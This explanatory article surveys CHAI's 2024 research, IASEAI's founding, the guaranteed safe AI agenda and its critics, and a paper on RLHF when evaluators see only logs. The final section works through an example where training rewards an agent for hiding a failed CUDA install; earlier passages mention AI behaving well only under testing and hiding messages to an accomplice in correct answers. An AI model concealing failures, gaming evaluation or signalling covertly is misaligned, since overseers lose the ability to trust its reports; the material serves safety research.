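# The Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2024: guaranteed safe AI, partial observability, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and the start of IASEAI

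## The center in 2024 and the founding of IASEAI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how to build AI systems that people can rely on to act in their interest. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard university textbook on AI, has led it since it opened in August 2016. In 2024 its researchers worked on mathematical safety guarantees, the weaknesses of training AI with human judgments, and the ranking of social media posts. Russell also spent part of that year setting up a separate organization, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which first met in Paris in February 2025.

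CHAI is part of Berkeley's AI research lab. Russell (2023) wrote in *Progress Report* that the center aims to turn AI research as a whole "towards provably beneficial systems", meaning systems that can be proved mathematically to make people better off. In 2024 Russell was faculty director and Mark Nitzberg was executive director. By early 2025 Anca Dragan, a roboticist and one of the center's senior researchers, was also directing AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

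Donors fund the center. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a program on risks from advanced AI, gave $5.6 million at the launch, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, and later renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years. The two grants total about $17.6 million. A separate budget of $500,000 over two years covered interns' stipends, software and compute. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists this money as a grant to a partner nonprofit.

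### The idea behind the center

Russell's program starts from a criticism of what he calls the standard model of AI research, in which a person fixes a goal, such as winning a chess game or getting to the airport, and the machine computes actions that achieve it. This did little harm in the laboratory. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian-language account of an October 2026 interview, gives Russell's example of a robot that can only roll around a lab. It can safely take "go to the elevator" literally, because the person giving the order can foresee nearly everything it might do. A system with many more options in the wider world can satisfy the words of a goal while ruining what the person wanted. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

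His alternative is a machine that tries to achieve what people want, starts out unsure what that is, and learns it from what they do and say. A household robot that tidies an apartment while its owner is at work can illustrate these terms.

A *state* is the condition of the apartment at one moment. The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. *Reward* is a score for a single state, and *return* is the total reward over a whole sequence of states, such as an afternoon. A robot that breaks a vase at one o'clock and then cleans well leaves a tidy apartment at five, but its return for the afternoon may still be low, because every state after one o'clock includes a broken vase.

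Nobody can write down a reward function for a good apartment, so developers infer one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which AI companies use to train chatbots, the owner would watch recordings of two afternoons, pick the better one, and repeat this for many pairs. A program then searches for the reward function that best explains the choices. It usually assumes that people choose with some noise, and that the afternoon with the higher return wins more often the larger its lead. If G(A) and G(B) are the two returns, the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is:

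P(owner prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

The owner picks A half the time when the returns are equal and about 88 percent of the time when A leads by 2 points. Once the program has its reward function, further training adjusts the robot's policy to collect as much of that reward as possible. The reward function is an estimate that can only reflect what the recordings showed, and CHAI researchers proved theorems about this weakness in 2024.

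In an *assistance game*, the owner and the robot share one reward function, but only the owner knows it. The robot begins with probabilities over what the owner might want and treats everything the owner does as evidence. Suppose it finds a stack of old newspapers by the door and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they are trash. Throwing out trash is worth 1 point to the owner, and throwing out papers the owner was saving is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. Leaving the stack alone is worth 0. If the robot proposes to throw the papers out and lets the owner veto it, the owner will agree if they are trash and refuse if they are not, so the expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The robot therefore does best by letting the owner decide, even though nobody programmed it to obey.

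In general, if U is the value of an action to the human, the expected value of max(U, 0) is at least as high as both zero and the expected value of U. This inequality is the core of "The Off-Switch Game", a CHAI paper whose first version appeared in November 2016, according to Timelines. In the paper, the human vetoes an action by switching the robot off, and the robot has a reason to allow it.

The result requires an owner who knows what they want and vetoes the right things. If the owner vetoes at random, deference is worth much less. The robot must also have real doubt. A robot that is certain the newspapers are trash expects 1 point whether it asks or not, so it gains nothing by asking and will stop if questions carry even a small penalty. Because doubt gives the robot its reason to defer, a machine that wrongly believes it has finished learning is as dangerous as one with a fixed goal.

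Russell has since become warier of the word "alignment", which usually means making an AI's goals match people's. In the October 2026 interview he said that he first used the term in 2014 and now regrets it, because it suggests perfect agreement, which he considers unattainable, and a one-time procedure after which the machine can run by itself. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, the interview took place just after OpenAI dropped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had shown it to be deceptive. Russell said of that decision, "I think it's about time."

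### What CHAI and its people did in 2024

The main work of the year, in order:

- **January:** CHAI opens the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a contest to design better rules for ordering social media feeds. A field experiment follows.
- **February:** CHAI researchers release their proofs about RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what an AI does.
- **April:** *Science* publishes "Regulating advanced artificial agents", with Russell among its authors.
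- **May:** A position paper by Russell and many co-authors lays out "guaranteed safe AI". A steering committee under Russell begins to prepare IASEAI.
- **November:** IASEAI incorporates.
- **December:** CHAI researchers release further proofs, on assistance games in which the human or the AI has an incomplete view.

CHAI's role in these projects varied. The ranking challenge was the center's own project. The proofs came mostly from its students and staff, working with Russell and Dragan. The *Science* article and the position paper had authors at many institutions, including Russell. The center also announced a workshop on safety in reinforcement learning, with papers due on May 10, and a Stanford talk by Rachel Freedman, one of its doctoral students, on the problems of RLHF and on how an AI should choose which human teacher to ask. Russell also appears among the scientists of the *International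 Dialogues on AI Safety*. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), participants at the group's September 2024 meeting in Venice called for research that would let states verify the safety claims of developers and of other states.

### How IASEAI began

IASEAI grew out of disappointment with governments. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but by the following spring the momentum toward cooperation had stalled. A steering committee chaired by Russell convened in May 2024 to create a worldwide civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI, and the organization incorporated as a nonprofit that November. The most precise source for these dates is CDAC Network, a humanitarian alliance that later joined IASEAI as an affiliate. Its executive director, Helen McElhinney, sits on IASEAI's Council, so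 the dates are best read as the association's own version.

CDAC Network names only Russell from IASEAI's steering committee and does not give the country of incorporation. IASEAI has its headquarters in Paris. Russell is president, Nitzberg has served as interim executive director, and Amir Banifatemi sits on the board. Although the two top posts went to the two people who ran CHAI, the evidence that IASEAI was a CHAI project is weak, and Russell and Nitzberg seem to have acted as individuals. Neither CDAC Network's account nor *The path to safe, ethical AI*, a conference report from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, mentions CHAI. The report introduces Russell as IASEAI's president and a Berkeley professor.

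At least some of IASEAI's money came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) records a recommended grant of $1,850,000 for general support. The institute published the record on February 1, 2025, five days before the Paris conference opened and nearly nine months after the steering committee first met, so it is unclear who covered the costs in 2024. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, was a keynote speaker at the conference and a co-author of the position paper on guaranteed safe AI.

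Attendance in Paris was free but by invitation only. People applied by submitting either a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The Field Guide does not give the number of applicants or the selection criteria. CDAC Network writes that the event "drew thousands of participants", which seems too high for an invitation-only meeting in a conference center unless it includes people who watched the livestream.

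### Safety and ethics in one room

The conference took place on February 6 and 7, 2025, at OECD headquarters, with more than 40 talks. Russell opened it by saying that humanity could have safe and ethical AI or no AI at all, and was currently pursuing "a third option". Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* also reports that Russell compared AI to an airplane that the whole human race is about to board, that must stay in the air forever, and for which no safety standards exist.

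The program brought together two groups that had often disagreed. AI safety researchers worry mainly about losing control of very capable systems. AI ethics researchers study existing harms, such as discrimination, disinformation and the concentration of power, and many of them have argued that talk of future catastrophe distracts from these harms.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, spoke by video about whether AI systems understand what they process. Hinton thinks they do, in much the way that people do, and argued that without scientific agreement on this, people will misjudge what the systems can do. He added that AI systems can share far more of what they have learned at once than people can. According to *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, a set of slides by Knott, a computer scientist in Wellington, Tegmark argued that society can get the benefits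 it wants from "tool AI" and that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can, would mean "game over for humanity". Tegmark pointed to medicines as proof that regulation can work, since drug companies do not tell the regulator that next year's release is inevitable.

Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, said the main problems were social and political, because companies' interests differ from society's. He said the likely results were greater inequality and a market dominated by one firm. The journalist Maria Ressa blamed recommendation algorithms for an information system that rewards lying, and told the AI researchers in the audience that they shared the responsibility. Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental costs, warned that more efficient models may increase energy use, because people use them more when they are cheaper to run.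 She wanted regulators to require companies to account fully for their energy use.

One reason for these people to share an association is that their complaints have a similar structure. The company in Stiglitz's argument and the machine in Russell's both pursue an objective that leaves out things people care about, and both get more harmful as they get more capable. These people also need some of the same institutions. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, told a panel that nobody yet knows which limits and standards to set, and that governments should start building the capacity to respond now. That capacity would be useful against both a biased hiring system and an uncontrollable agent. Some technical problems are shared too. Learning one reward function from thousands of people who disagree is both an ethical problem and an alignment problem. Evi Micha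 presented work showing that the Bradley–Terry approach to RLHF breaks basic principles of social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn wrote that safety discussions at the week's side events, including IASEAI's, seriously addressed present-day harms.

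Still, the allies disagree about which problems matter most. Stiglitz argues that the main problems aren't technical, and if so, provably safe systems, half of the association's strategy, would leave most of the damage in place. In Tegmark's view, a fair tax regime for AI companies does little good once someone builds a machine that no one can control. The association can endorse both positions as long as it does not have to rank them.

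The published criticism of the conference was about its audience. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), by an attendee from a group that itself lobbies for AI safety rules, observed that the conference "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety" and argued that the debate has to include people who distrust regulation. Some of those people were in Paris that week for a separate conference on AI, science and society, where Knott heard Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, call AI regulation "medieval".

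### The call to action and the summit

On the final day, IASEAI issued a ten-point call to action addressed to lawmakers, researchers and the public. IASEAI asked them to recognize the significance of recent developments in AI, prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society, and increase publicly funded research. It also recommended international cooperation and binding safety standards.

The AI Action Summit opened three days later, on February 10, with about 60 heads of state and other political leaders. The call came too late to have much chance of changing anything. France already wanted to stress "action" over the safety concerns of earlier summits and to stop short of binding rules, as The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation* (2025) reported. Anne Bouverot, who spoke for the French side, said the organizers did not want to spend their time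 "talking only about the risks".

The summit's statement reflects that choice. The text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published describes AI as a "major paradigm shift", which comes close to the recognition that IASEAI had asked for. But no evidence links the phrase to IASEAI's call, and people had described AI that way for years. The text then turns to digital divides and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Knott, who counted 58 signatory countries, found nothing concrete in the statement about AI risk or safety, and no mention of the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, for opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "strangle" AI, while the British government complained that the statement was too vague on global governance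 and did too little on national security. At a workshop of national AI safety institutes, speakers called the summit a wasted opportunity.

In his slides, Knott raised the practical problem of how to get the content of side events into the agreements that leaders sign. In February 2025, IASEAI had no way to do this.

### The association since Paris

The second conference ran from February 24 to 26, 2026, at UNESCO House in Paris (Werner 2026, *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*). More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. The governance half of the program included a full-day workshop titled "Who Watches the Watchers?", and Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a session on an index of AI and human rights and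 a review of trends in AI governance. Tegmark had spoken in 2025 about "red lines", limits that no developer may cross. A year later, the conference as a whole urgently called for international red lines, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference*.

IASEAI has also begun to appear where governments meet. On February 20, 2026, four days before the second conference, Russell spoke for the association at a session for policymakers in New Delhi. Digital Watch Observatory's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarizes his argument that safe operation is both a technical and a governance problem, and that countries have to act together because the harms cross borders. This only partly answers Knott's question, because speaking alongside a summit is still well short of writing its agreements.

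The association has more than 2,000 members, according to CDAC Network. Organizations can join as affiliates, as Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has done. A Council develops policy positions through committees on community, research, policy and education. The community committee includes Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, both known for work on present-day harms. McElhinney is to lead a working group on people's right to know when an AI system is shaping decisions about them. The ethics side therefore has at least a formal role in running the association, in addition to speaking at its events.

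The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), published on July 17, 2026, lists a second recommended grant to the association, of $1,950,000, again for general support. It also repeats the association's mission to ensure that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". Russell and his co-authors had tried to define "guaranteed" precisely in their May 2024 position paper.

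## The argument for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently powerful AI should have to show in numbers how safe their systems are, much as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants have to meet strict safety standards. The position paper defines a family of approaches, sorts existing research programs by how much safety each would give if it worked, and answers objections. It reports no experiments and does not claim that the architecture is new, suggesting that a problem-solving program from 1961 may have been the first to use it.

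David Dalrymple, then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Joar Skalse of Oxford led the drafting. Russell was one of six core authors, along with Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Sanjit Seshia, Steve Omohundro and Christian Szegedy, and nine more people contributed. Dalrymple, Russell, Bengio and Tegmark trace the paper to the Bletchley summit, where they learned how similar their research agendas were. The paper is therefore a joint statement by several research programs, including Russell's.

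### Why testing falls short

AI companies mostly check a model by having testers look for failures, including "red teams" who try to provoke harmful behavior. The developer then fixes what they find. If the testers find nothing, the model may be safe, or they may have missed something. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety measures within a day.

Failure rates estimated from testing are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely, which suggests that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of passing the test. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one per million miles, the developer needs about three million miles without a failure.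 For a rate of one per billion, it needs about three billion. Even then, the estimate holds only while road conditions stay the same, and they could change if human drivers got used to the cars and began to drive more aggressively around them. A capable AI might also recognize that it is being tested and behave well only then.

The paper uses bridges as a historical comparison. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. This is good evidence that better theory makes engineering safer, but it is rather weak evidence for the value of proofs. As the critic Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), structural engineers use their models to estimate how likely a bridge is to fail, and nobody treats these estimates as guarantees.

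"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls on developers to give an explicit safety argument that ends in a number. Suppose a car has two sensors, each of which misses a pedestrian one time in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. Fog that blinds both sensors would make this figure badly wrong, but a regulator can see that the argument assumes independence and can ask about fog.

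Russell applied this standard to the industry in December 2024, as a panelist for a safety index that graded OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and Zhipu AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2024 in Review* (2024), Russell said that "none of the current activity provides any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety". He doubted that anyone could provide one for "giant black boxes" trained on vast amounts of data. The position paper proposes avoiding this difficulty by checking the black box's outputs rather than the box itself.

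### The three components

In a guaranteed safe system, an AI's output takes effect only after a check. The *world model* is a mathematical description of what the output would do to the world. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and the world model has to cover every future effect that matters to it. The *verifier* works out whether the output, or the policy that produces it, meets the specification in the world model. In the paper's notation, a specification ψ gives each pair of a policy π and a world model m a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the policy avoids an accident. The verifier computes or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range, such as above 0.9999.

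One of the paper's examples is translating software from the old programming language C into a newer one such as Rust, which rules out many memory errors. A C program might, for example, receive customers' names over the internet and store each in a space for 100 characters. A language model writes the Rust version. The world model describes which inputs can arrive and what an attacker can do. For instance, an attacker might be able to send any text but not tamper with the processor. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security hole. The paper does not name a verifier for this example, but the obvious choice is a proof checker, a program that confirms each step of a mathematical proof. The proof would have to show that the specification holds for every input the world model allows.

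Even this simple case needs human judgment. If the C program overwrites neighboring memory whenever a name has 101 characters, no translation can both copy its behavior and be secure. Somebody has to decide that the two programs must match only on names of up to 100 characters, and decide what the new program should do with longer names.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety it would give:

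| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator trained on data | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, which people can test against known science | Plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Standardized tests |
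| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomized tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify physics soundly | Formal logic, with neural networks for some human concepts | Fuzzing: automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that people have audited | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
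| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the chance of failure, including proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

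Only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. RLHF, which relies on human judges, fits level 1 of the specification scale. The code translator would combine a level 3 specification, a level 9 verifier and a hand-written world model, which the paper places at level 4 or 5.

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. This may be impossible for an economy or an ecosystem, so "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" suggests that AI could write the models as readable programs or infer a range of theories from data. People are even harder to model, since an accurate and understandable model of human behavior would itself be an artificial general intelligence. The paper's solution is to list what a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and to require safety in every case. A household robot would have to be safe whether the person beside it steps left, steps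 right or stands still. This requirement can make the robot too cautious to be useful. If the list includes the person lunging at the robot's knife, the robot may never be allowed to chop vegetables.

Developers usually train AI to maximize a reward, but a specification must be something a system can satisfy completely. The system can stop once it has met the specification, whereas an AI that maximizes an unlimited reward always has a reason to seek more.

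Russell's "provably beneficial AI" is one of the paper's central examples, and the paper presents assistance games, in which only the human knows the reward function, as a source of specifications. A verifier could check that the AI's policy in such a game benefits the human. The world model must then include how people's behavior relates to their preferences. The paper warns that even unlimited data often cannot identify a single reward function, and that the results are very sensitive to the developer's assumptions about how people choose.

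Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a verifier of a few hundred lines of code can check one. This makes proof writing an unusually safe job for an unreliable AI. Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model "hallucinates" a proof, because the verifier will reject it and make the model try again.

A correct answer could still carry a hidden message, because a misaligned AI could signal to an accomplice by choosing a particular answer from many correct ones. Nora Ammann, a contributor to the paper, addresses this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. If the verifier also proves that only one answer is correct, the AI can either give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This doesn't work for code translation, because many different Rust programs would be correct. The fallback there is to limit how much information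 the AI's choice can convey.

### What a wrong world model costs

Any such proof is about the model, so the guarantee is only as good as the match between the model and the world. The paper gives a simple formula for this. Suppose a policy is provably safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The chance that the model is right at every step, and hence that the policy is safe in reality, is at least:

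(1 − ε)^n

A model with an error rate of one in 1,000 steps has about a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) of completing 1,000 steps without an error. With an error rate of one in a million, the chance is about 99.9 percent. To guarantee 99 percent safety over 1,000 steps, the model can be wrong only about once in 100,000.

These are lower bounds, and the real system may be much safer because many modeling errors are harmless. But the bounds fall the longer the system runs. A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day. With an error rate of one in a million per step, the lower bound is about 0.92 after one day and 0.07 after thirty.

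The formula also takes ε as given, but establishing it is the hard part. ε must hold in the situations the AI's own actions create, which may be unlike those in which engineers tested the model. An AI that searches hard for plans that pass the check may favor plans that exploit the model's mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about specifications, saying that a measure that usually tracks harm can stop doing so once a system optimizes for it.

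In practice, they propose approving a system for a limited time, comparing its observations with the model's predictions, and handing control to a simpler backup when the two diverge. Ammann describes a version in which the verifier only has to show that the backup could still rescue the system after the next couple of steps, which is much easier than proving the advanced controller safe forever. Dividing a day into short periods doesn't by itself change the product in the formula, so most of the benefit has to come from fresh measurements and from catching errors before they do damage.

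### Can proofs reach the physical world?

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, but the threats people worry about are physical and social. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software was free of certain internal bugs, but the proof could not rule out a short circuit or a defective transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

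Dickson also writes that supporters of the approach hope for failure rates of zero, which is unfair to the paper. Agustín Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's program, replied that a specification can contain probabilities of harm and that the approach does not depend on a zero failure rate. The definition supports this reply, but the reply does not answer Dickson's larger point, since a bound of one in a million also needs a trustworthy model.

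The two sides engage most closely over the test case of viruses. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. A multi-year effort at Google to map one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

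Ammann answers that safety needs a model whose predictions are true, even if they are vague. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be enough to prove that nothing melts. To prove that a virus cannot infect people, one could check every pairing of its proteins with the proteins on the surface of human cells and show that none would let the virus in. Ammann accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

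The reply shows that a safety proof needs less than Dickson asks for, but not that this smaller task is feasible. Someone would still have to predict how proteins interact, with an error bound good enough for a guarantee, and Ammann admits that the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted and became one of its sharpest critics, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The paper also contains a far more modest idea, a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which could check orders against a fixed list without simulating bodies.

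Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is true, and a good reason to prefer explicit models where they exist, but it doesn't show whether anyone can build one for a given problem. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good world models must be possible. But the AI's predictions could be excellent and still be in a form that no human can audit.

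### Can anyone define harm?

Under the paper's candidate definition, an event causes harm if the outcome is worse than a default level and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 1, an AI's medical advice leaves a patient at 0.4, and other advice would have led to 0.8. If the default is 0.7, the AI has caused harm. If the patient was gravely ill and the default is 0.3, it has not, even though better advice was available. Much of the moral disagreement is therefore about where to set the default, which can't be settled mathematically. The paper calls the definition a starting point and describes using it in a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

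Dickson's example is misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, and a chatbot's developer cannot know where its answers will end up. Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that the limits on specifying correct behavior are theoretical. In ongoing work, Young proves that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behavior are NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. This matters less for a gatekeeper that can reject whatever it fails to verify in time, although one that rejects nearly everything would be useless.

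Ammann agrees with the critics about chatbots because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She recommends the approach for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, where engineers can often specify the dangerous states directly without defining harm in general.

This concession supports a complaint Hatfield-Dodds made in response to Ammann's article. He wrote that supporters cite the dangers of general AI to explain why the method matters, but turn to closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible. He called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Ammann's best answer is that narrow guarantees could add up. For example, a secure power grid is harder for a rogue AI, or a person using one, to attack. That is a reasonable case for the work, but it makes guaranteed safe AI more a way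 to protect the world from dangerous systems than a way to make those systems safe.

### The turn toward software

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, which Dalrymple designed, has moved in the same direction. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to run advanced AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, in order to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025 ARIA canceled a planned phase to train specialized AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, and that general-purpose models would probably soon acquire many of the needed skills anyway.

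Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the new program thesis of May 2026, moves the £18 million set aside for training AI into tools for modeling and proof. In it, Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program has £59 million in total backing, and AI progress disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use models might not become openly available. ARIA dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. The program ends in late 2027.

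So faster AI progress has helped with writing proofs but hurt the part of the plan that was supposed to constrain AI. Hatfield-Dodds had said in his talk that he likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but that it does not replace work on AI safety.

Verified software, at least, now exists. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, which describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on automatically generated inputs to find bugs. Claude still found bugs in them that had gone undetected for years, which is better evidence for the guaranteed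 safe AI paper's case against relying on tests than anything in that paper.

The project has all three components. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a world model made up of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The specification is that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs cover 239 entry points and every input under 64 megabytes, far more than any tester could try. On the paper's scale, Claude took the verifier from fuzzing (levels 4 and 5) to proof (level 9).

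The other two components hardly had to improve. People designed the processor and wrote down how it works, so it is much easier to model than a cell or a crowd. "Does not crash" makes sense as a requirement for almost any program, but a library could meet it and still give the wrong answer every time.

Progress in pure mathematics has been similarly one-sided. By the time Ammann replied to the critics, AI systems' success rate on a standard set of formal mathematics problems had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Claude had written in 11 days. Mathematicians had already stated the theorem exactly, and it makes no claim about the physical world, so the proof needed no new specification or world model. Dickson's prediction that AI would help with proofs well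 before it helped with models and specifications has so far been right.

World models for industry still take a lot of human work. One team in ARIA's program interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business to model how medicines reach patients. In the new thesis, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. For Russell's preferred specification, an AI that is provably beneficial to people, the assumption to audit is how people's words and actions relate to what they want.

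## Proofs about evaluators who see only part of what an AI does

RLHF relies on a similar assumption, that the people comparing an AI's outputs know what the AI did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was holding it. The problem is more serious with agents that browse the web or run commands on a computer, because their users often see only a summary or a log. A safety specification learned from such judgments would contain the same errors.

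*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves results about RLHF under partial observability, when the human sees only part of the state of the world. Leon Lang of the University of Amsterdam wrote the paper with five Berkeley researchers, including Russell and Dragan, and they presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### What RLHF learns from a partial view

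In the model, the AI sees the full state at every step and the human sees only an observation of it. A sequence of states s therefore leaves a record o, such as a log file. The human forms a belief B(s | o), a probability for each sequence that might have produced the record, and averages the returns:

believed return of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

The human then compares records by the Bradley–Terry formula, using believed returns in place of true ones.

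Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the human had seen everything, so it assigns each sequence of states the return the human believes it had, based on the observations. If comparisons are unlimited and each state always produces the same observation, the trained policy maximizes how good its behavior looks to the human. If the human saw everything, the same procedure would recover the true returns up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

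### A hidden error message

The paper's main example is an agent that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The human sees only the log. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it while hiding any error message. Stopping gives a return of 1, a successful installation gives 11, and a logged failure gives −4. A hidden failure gives −5 because the human penalizes hiding it by 1. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time.

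A log that mentions only the driver could mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. A human who thinks these equally likely values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is higher than the −4 for an honest error message.

| Policy after installing the driver | True value | Apparent value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and log any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 |
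| Try CUDA and hide any failure | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF favors hiding failures, which looks 1 point better than logging them but is actually half a point worse. If q is the probability the human gives to a driver-only log concealing a failure, that log is worth 1 − 6q to them. Honest logging wins only when this value falls below −4, which requires q to exceed 5/6, or about 83 percent.

Greater suspicion can also make things worse. Suppose CUDA would install successfully only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. A human with a suspicion of 0.9 values the resulting log at −4.4. Trying the CUDA installation with normal logging has an expected return of −2.5, and the human values it accurately. RLHF therefore trains the agent to show that it is not hiding anything by attempting an installation that will probably fail.

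### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define the *overestimation error* of a sequence as the amount by which its believed return exceeds its true return, or zero if it does not. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the true return exceeds the believed return, or zero if it does not. Each policy has an average overestimation error and an average underestimation error over the sequences it produces.

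Compared with the best policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and is actually worse. The paper illustrates overjustification with a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did. The adviser is better informed, but no time is left to plan the next steps.

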